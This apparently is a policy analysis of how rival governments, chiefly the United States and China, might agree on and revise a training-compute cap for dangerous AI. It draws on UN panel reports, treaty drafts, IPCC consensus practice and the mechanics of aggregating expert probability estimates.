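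The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) notes that developers set their own risk thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification, and that government experts mostly see the test data developers choose to share. It also finds that AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs to use biological weapons, but that scientists still understand the extent of the risk poorly.

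The September brief on the Hugging Face break-in from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to addressing a dangerous capability. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An onset estimate needs shared definitions like this, but this one describes an outcome rather than a test that a model could pass. The panel's latest output, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises, covers what countries need to benefit from AI and does not address thresholds.

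The mandate of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would also be an obstacle. The resolution that created the panel excludes military uses of AI, and the panel takes this to rule out the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. Any estimate it made for chemical and biological weapons would then have to leave out state programmes.

National AI safety and security institutes, which test models for their governments, formed an international network in November 2024. They have the most relevant skills, but China was not among the ten founding members, and their joint exercises have mainly compared testing methods. The UN panel's report describes the network as one of several partial and ad hoc venues for dialogue.

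None of these bodies can settle the matter without the United States and China, which train nearly all the leading models. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* ("Five-year cycle of AI safety talks has brought no progress", 2026) reports the view of the AI100 project that rules on AI risks are possible only if the two countries cooperate. Neither government appears to have endorsed a compute cap or an estimate to base one on. The US government has recently acted on the capabilities of finished models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that it asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that it could assess the model, and had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models because of their cyber capabilities. China's vote for the UN panel shows support for a shared scientific review but does not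 commit it to anything on compute.

### What treaty proposals say about the number

Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China can veto a new threshold from the technical body, and an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless both countries approve it. A conference reviews the whole agreement every three years. Scher and colleagues give only a few governments a say so that the rules can change quickly.

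A government with a veto can weaken the cap by blocking updates to it. Suppose the technical body wants to lower the cap because algorithms have improved, and one government objects. The old cap stays in force while the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous AI keeps falling. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a two-year dispute has the same effect as raising the cap ninefold.

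An agreement could reverse the default, so that the cap falls to a third of its level each year unless both governments agree to hold it. Deadlock would then make the rule stricter. The government that wanted a lower cap would have a reason to drag out the talks, but if the talks fail, a stricter cap is probably the safer result.

The 2025 "Pause Button" paper proposes that regulators regularly convene an expert panel and have the power to act quickly on its advice. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the FLOP threshold without full approval by Parliament.

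Rival governments could check the test scores that would trigger each change more easily than they could check a probability. But the method only revises a number already chosen. If a score that once took 10^25 FLOP now takes a quarter of that, the limit falls to a quarter of its previous level, whether or not it was right to begin with. Governments would also have to negotiate which tests to use, since the compute needed for a given score has fallen much faster in mathematics than in broad knowledge.

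Another kind of treaty text bans development above an agreed threshold and leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Until that agency existed, diplomats would probably have to handle every revision to the threshold themselves.

### How the IPCC reaches agreed ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988, is the obvious model for turning disputed evidence into something they all accept. Governments help choose the questions, and scientists write the report and revise it over several rounds of review. Government delegates must then agree by consensus on every line of a short summary for policymakers. The scientists attend and can reject wording that the full report doesn't support.

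The authors use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. If their confidence is high enough, they can add a probability in standard terms. The table applies the terms for low probabilities to the illustrative distribution, which has a median of 10^29 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude.

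| IPCC term | Probability | Highest cap at which the term describes the chance that the onset is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10^28.1 FLOP |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 10^26.4 FLOP |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | 10^25.7 FLOP |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 10^24.3 FLOP |

Terms like "very unlikely" are too coarse for setting a cautious cap. The biological anchors give a probability of about 3% that 10^24 FLOP is enough to make AI dangerous with current algorithms, the Direct Approach gives about 9%, and time horizons give about 0.001%. Delegates could unanimously approve the sentence "it is very unlikely that 10^24 FLOP is enough", because it is true of all three estimates. A government that tolerates a 1% risk would still not know whether to accept a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

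The rule about confidence would cause more trouble. Experts would probably have low confidence in any probability at such low compute. IPCC authors normally give no probability when confidence is low, so governments would get an honest answer without a number.

A consensus estimate can also leave out extreme outcomes. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by up to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That figure excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists understood it too poorly. The summary mentioned the omission, but readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for an upper limit. In its 2021 report, the IPCC did better by adding that it could not rule out a rise of nearly two metres by 2100 if emissions were very high. A panel on compute could likewise list low amounts of training compute at which it can't rule out that AI becomes dangerous,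 even if it can't agree on how likely this is.

Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the result later, but it also lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 delegates cut figures showing emissions by groups of richer and poorer countries from an IPCC summary, although the figures stayed in the full report. Governments might similarly cut a chart of what each possible cap would cost American and Chinese developers.

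The most obvious difference between AI and climate change is speed. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that an IPCC cycle takes six or seven years. With algorithms improving threefold a year, an estimate of the training compute at which AI becomes dangerous would be too high by a factor of 729 after six years.

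The UN panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. Its members need only broad consensus and do not have to endorse every point. But the report therefore represents no government's position, so any government can ignore it. Oweke also points out that the founding resolution does not say how the panel should decide its own procedures, and that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

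As a compromise, governments could approve the method line by line every few years, and experts could apply it every few months without further approval. Governments would have to agree to accept each estimate before seeing it, which they may well refuse to do.

### Evidence that nobody can share

Climate scientists everywhere can work from the same temperature records, but the equivalent records for AI belong to a few companies. MIRI's draft agreement would make developers report their code, data and estimated FLOP for every monitored run, but only after it took effect, and governments have to choose the first cap before then.

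The United States and China could make a good deal of progress toward one estimate by themselves. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Each government could order its own companies to disclose their training compute to a joint group of scientists.

Neither government could be sure that the other was telling the truth, though, and either might benefit from reporting a false figure. Suppose a model that proves dangerous took 10^26 FLOP to train. The illustrative probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a dangerous model then rises to 9.3%. If the developer's government wants a high cap and reports 10^27 FLOP instead, the probability would be only 3.9%. Inspectors could check the report against the number of chips and the length of the training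 run if they had access to both.

Test results are harder to share than compute figures. If a team finds a way to make a small model dangerous, that is a very strong reason to lower the cap, but sharing the finding would also show others how to do it. Under MIRI's draft, the details of tests stay secret unless the head of the technical body thinks releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction.

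If researchers publish tests that find no danger and withhold tests that find it, a panel that reads only published work will overestimate how much compute it takes to make AI dangerous. A few scientists from each of the two rival countries could examine the secret results and publish only the revised probability. Other governments would have to take that probability on trust, although scientists from both rivals would at least have signed it.

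### Reasons to shade the number

It is not obvious which governments would want a high estimate, and therefore a high cap. The country with the largest clusters would give up the most new training under a low cap, but the cap would also preserve its lead if everyone could keep using existing models. A country slightly behind might prefer a cap high enough to let it catch up. Countries that train no large models would give up little development of their own, though they would lose access to better models from abroad.

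How easily one expert can move a panel's estimate in whichever direction a government wants depends on how the panel combines its members' answers. For example, ten experts might each put the probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough to make AI dangerous at 0.6%, and one might then change that answer to suit their own government.

| Changed answer | Average of the ten probabilities | Geometric mean of the odds |
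|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5% | 0.9% |
| One in a billion | 0.54% | 0.13% |

An arithmetic mean lets a member who wants a lower cap pull the result that way with an extreme answer, and a geometric mean does the same for one who wants a higher cap. Delegations would soon notice this and argue for the rule that suited them. Taking the median of the ten answers would prevent both kinds of manipulation, but it would also ignore a single expert who had good reason to be worried.

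Governments could reduce political bias in a shared estimate by agreeing on how to combine the experts' estimates before anyone submits one. Anonymous answers would make it harder for a government to reward or punish its own experts. The panel should not decide how much risk is tolerable, because an expert who knows the tolerance can work backwards from the cap a government wants to the estimate that would justify it. None of this helps if a government nominates only people who already agree with it.

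### A figure, a range or several distributions

A panel could most simply issue one figure, such as 10^24.3 FLOP as the level with a 1% chance of being enough to train a dangerous AI. One figure would fit easily into a treaty, but a government that tolerated only a 0.1% chance could not work out its own cap from it. Under the illustrative distribution, that cap would be 10^22.8 FLOP. A single figure also hides whether the experts agreed or compromised. The IPCC declined to give a best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2013 because the lines of evidence disagreed.

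A range with a stated level of confidence shows the uncertainty more openly. The illustrative distribution would give "very likely between 10^25.7 and 10^32.3 FLOP", perhaps with low confidence. But a cautious cap lies below that range, and the range shows only that about 5% of the probability is there. A panel that preferred ranges would therefore also have to give a separate probability for each cap under discussion.

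The third possibility is to publish the rival distributions side by side, each with its capability, date and method. The UN panel already does something similar for economics. Its July report sets out forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also reports that experts in one large survey disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than how fast AI would advance. A similar analysis for compute could separate disagreement about which danger matters from disagreement about how much compute it takes to create that danger.

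Keeping the distributions separate makes it easy for negotiators to pick the one they like. A government that wanted a cap of 10^27 FLOP could cite the extrapolation from time horizons, whose 1% quantile is 10^27.4 FLOP. A government that wanted to forbid nearly all training could cite the Direct Approach, whose 1% quantile is 10^19.3 FLOP. Separate distributions are still probably the most useful output, because governments can see what a cap depends on and can specify in the agreement how to combine them.

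Governments may not need to agree on the estimate. Suppose one government thinks the median onset is 10^29 FLOP and tolerates a 1% risk, while another thinks it is 10^27.6 and tolerates 5%. With a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, both arrive at a cap of about 10^24.3 FLOP, although their medians differ by a factor of more than 20. If their caps differ, they can adopt the lower one, provided the more permissive government gets something in return. Revising this bargain is harder than making it, because new evidence may move the two caps by different amounts and the governments would have no shared method for deciding how much to change the agreed cap.
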